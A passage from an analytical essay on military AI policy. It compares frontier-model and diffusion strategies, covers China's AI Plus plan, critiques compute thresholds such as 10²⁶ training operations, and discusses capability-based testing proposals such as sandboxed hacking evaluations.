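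Other tasks can be done only by models above a certain level of capability. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so every time, so giving the older model to more people would not have helped much. Grossman and Goldman give a counterexample, in which smaller, specialised models found some of the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found in spring 2026. But a flaw is easier to find once someone else has found it, and finding one is only one step in breaking into a network.

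Their dismissal of AGI is less persuasive. They note that calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for decades and argue that passing another abstract test does not win wars. That is a good argument against treating one test score as decisive, but they do not address the possibility that more general systems will do the research, planning and programming that analytic superiority requires. They also wrote that large gaps remained in AI's reasoning, in the same month that models reached 94% on FrontierMath.

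Grossman and Goldman end with a thought experiment. One side uses the latest frontier models to support its commanders and supply a distant war. The other puts small, "good enough" language models on mobile phones and links nearby phones into a network. Grossman and Goldman don't say which side would win. The side with the phones would have an advantage if jamming cut both armies off from their data centres, but the side with the frontier models might have the advantage if its models could break into the phones.

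### China's policy of spreading AI

China is the usual example of a country that puts adoption first. In August 2025 its State Council published the AI Plus plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on the economics of AI, gives the plan's targets as 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and claims that China is racing to spread AI rather than to reach AGI.

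The targets are less informative than they look. The plan refers to the spread of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, so someone with an AI assistant on their phone might count towards the targets without working any better. The targets are also goals rather than results, and an official under pressure to meet them may install software that nobody needs, a familiar problem with numerical targets.

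China relies on *military-civil fusion*, a policy of drawing universities, laboratories and private companies into defence work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* describes how a commercial technique can pass through procurement into military use and then spread through further contracts and changes in doctrine. It cites a Georgetown study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes were the main suppliers, but many less traditional firms also won contracts.

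The Chinese military therefore has many routes for buying AI, but contracts don't show whether its units adopt AI faster than American ones.

The contrast with America is also weaker than it first appears. Grossman and Goldman criticise Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for its fixation on the "latest and greatest" models, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute praises it as an attempt to speed up diffusion. Both have a point, because Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of release but also gave every military department, command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects that would copy the lead projects. The Pentagon had a diffusion policy but had trouble carrying it out, as several months later it had missed its own deadline for demonstrating the lead projects.

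China is also pursuing frontier AI. DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI, and Moonshot's models are only months behind the best American ones. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* gives a better description of the competition, with AGI as one of five races between the two countries. It argues that the United States has a narrow lead in that race and a weaker position in the other four.

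### How a count of calculations became a measure of danger

Some governments fear large models and have passed laws that regulate them by compute, the number of calculations developers use to train them. Gupta and Reddie trace this practice to research on how models improve. In 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that performance rises predictably as models and their training data grow. OpenAI extended the finding to language models in 2020 and added compute as a factor. In 2022, work on a model called Chinchilla showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text.

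Compute thus became a convenient proxy for how advanced a model was. Reports that some abilities appear abruptly in larger models made it natural to look for a threshold above which models become dangerous. Officials also knew how to control physical goods such as chips. Gupta and Reddie think a reasonable claim, "compute limits frontier research", gradually turned into an unreasonable one, "compute measures the risk of weaponisation".

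The most influential threshold for training compute is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than that, or with more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law passed that year uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

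A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about two operations, and learning from the error takes about four more.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
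|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| A model at the threshold | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 10²⁶ | 100% |

Training DeepSeek V3, the basis of the R1 model that shocked Washington, took about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered a report. Training a drone's vision model takes far less. China could also reach the threshold. H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 2.9 million chip-days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Huawei's Horinger data centre, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could in principle do this in about five weeks.

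In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI to other countries, which officials wanted to manage. The rule gave close allies easy access to advanced chips, set quotas for most other countries and denied the chips to rivals. It also restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models.

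The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said burdened American companies and damaged diplomacy. In December it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame the quick reversal on the lack of a clear definition of the harm the controls were meant to prevent. Nobody had to show that the harm had become less likely, so the debate shifted to trade and industry. A better definition might have made the reversal politically harder, but a new president who disliked the rule could still have withdrawn it.

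Khlaaf and colleagues instead point out that in 2024 almost no model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, so the reporting rule exempted the foundation models that armed forces were already using. They see this as another way in which surveillance and targeting escaped scrutiny. Training runs have grown since then and the threshold now catches more models, but regulators still cannot use it to determine whether a model is used to select targets or to answer customers' questions.

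### Testing what a model can do

Gupta and Reddie want governments to regulate AI by its effects. They would count a system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it is immediately capable of causing such harm. They would also include systems that create a "decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict" or substantially help people bring about any of these effects. A crop-monitoring model that needed extensive retraining before it could recognise tanks would not count.

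Evaluators would then test whether a system can carry out a dangerous task. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. To test hacking, evaluators would have a model attack vulnerable software in a sealed environment and record how often it succeeded and how long it took. To test military vision systems, they would degrade the images or simulate electronic warfare. Gupta and Reddie criticise the WMDP benchmark, a set of questions about weapons of mass destruction, because it measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out tasks.

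Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would design tests to run on a secure government computing system. If a test showed that a mid-range chip was enough for automated hacking, officials would update the export threshold to cover that chip.

This is a sensible way to find dangers that a compute threshold misses, but the definition is broad enough to include good logistics software, which might well decide a war. Testing also usually happens after a developer has built a model, while officials can estimate compute beforehand. A compute threshold could therefore help them choose which models to test first. Gupta and Reddie would keep thresholds for export controls, as long as test results determined where to set them.

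Analysts who relied on testing might still focus on the largest models. Tests on AISI's cyber ranges, which are close to what Gupta and Reddie recommend, showed in 2026 that new frontier models could do things earlier ones could not. In Ukraine, tests of effects would instead lead analysts to small vision models. Compute is therefore a better guide to danger in hacking than in drone warfare, and a single compute threshold can't work for both.

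### What falls between killer robots and AGI?

James Black of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, thinks debate about military AI usually focuses too narrowly on tactics, the ethics of autonomous weapons and the use of AI in targeting. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), he treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies and asks whether it favours attackers, spreads weapons, strengthens non-state groups, or changes which countries can compete.

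This complaint can also apply to AGI. A debate about the extremes of killer robots and superintelligence leaves little room for dull but important subjects such as data, training, procurement and doctrine. But Black includes a race for AGI among the dangers to peace, so treating AGI as a mere distraction would go beyond his argument.

AGI tends to dominate debates about AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI companies' promises that it will arrive soon skew discussions of how AI affects society. Definitions of AGI are also too loose to keep the argument rigorous. Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) notes that they range from matching human intelligence to creating a new form of life. Some people who warn of an AI race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the day after Trump's inauguration in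 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company stood to gain from government spending on AI, though that does not make his warning false.

An analyst who takes a broader view may try to account for everything and end up with no priorities. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, tried to avoid this by setting provisional priorities, though it stressed "deep uncertainty" and advised revising the order as evidence improved. That is good advice for a ministry with time to revise, but it does not settle how much to spend on frontier models now.

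### Which disagreements are real?

In some of these disputes, the writers are discussing different periods. Grossman and Goldman write about what a commander can use in the next conflict, the AI Futures Project about 2027 and after, and Narayanan and Kapoor about changes that take decades. A ministry can deploy today's models while watching for automated research, but it will have to choose between them when both need the same engineers or chips.

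Other disputes arise because analysts have different goals. Hendrycks and colleagues want to track chips largely to keep terrorists and rogue states from building dangerous AI. Gupta and Reddie judge chip controls mainly by whether they stop capable rivals from making weapons. Controls could keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states but still fail to stop those rivals. Khlaaf and colleagues are more concerned with civilians under surveillance or attack, who may be in danger whichever country leads.

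Writers who emphasise frontier models also concede more than their critics suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Schmidt, write that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it more systematically in the Second. They also write that even a superintelligent design for missile defence would take industrial capacity to build, and they urge states to secure their supplies of drone parts. Schmidt later co-wrote an article with Selina Xu urging Americans to stop obsessing over AGI, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are compatible, because the earlier paper rejected a rush to build superintelligence.

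Three disagreements remain even when people share a time horizon and a goal, and evidence could narrow each of them.

| Disagreement | Evidence for giving the frontier more weight | Evidence for giving it less |
|---|---|---|
| Will automated research greatly speed up AI progress? | METR's estimates keep rising well above a doubling | Scarce chips and slow experiments hold the pace near its present level |
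| Can a leader keep its lead? | Open-weight models fall further behind on difficult tasks | They continue to catch up within months |
| Will armed forces absorb better models quickly? | Each new model soon improves planning or operations | Staff get new models but work much as before |

At the end of 2026, the evidence on the first disagreement favours those who stress the frontier, though much of it comes from one company. The evidence on the other two mostly favours their critics. Officials gave the largest models too much weight when they used compute as a general measure of danger, and anyone who treats a lead of a few months as victory is making a similar mistake. But analysts who test each new frontier model's hacking ability are not giving these models too much weight, because a new one can change what attackers can do within weeks of its release.
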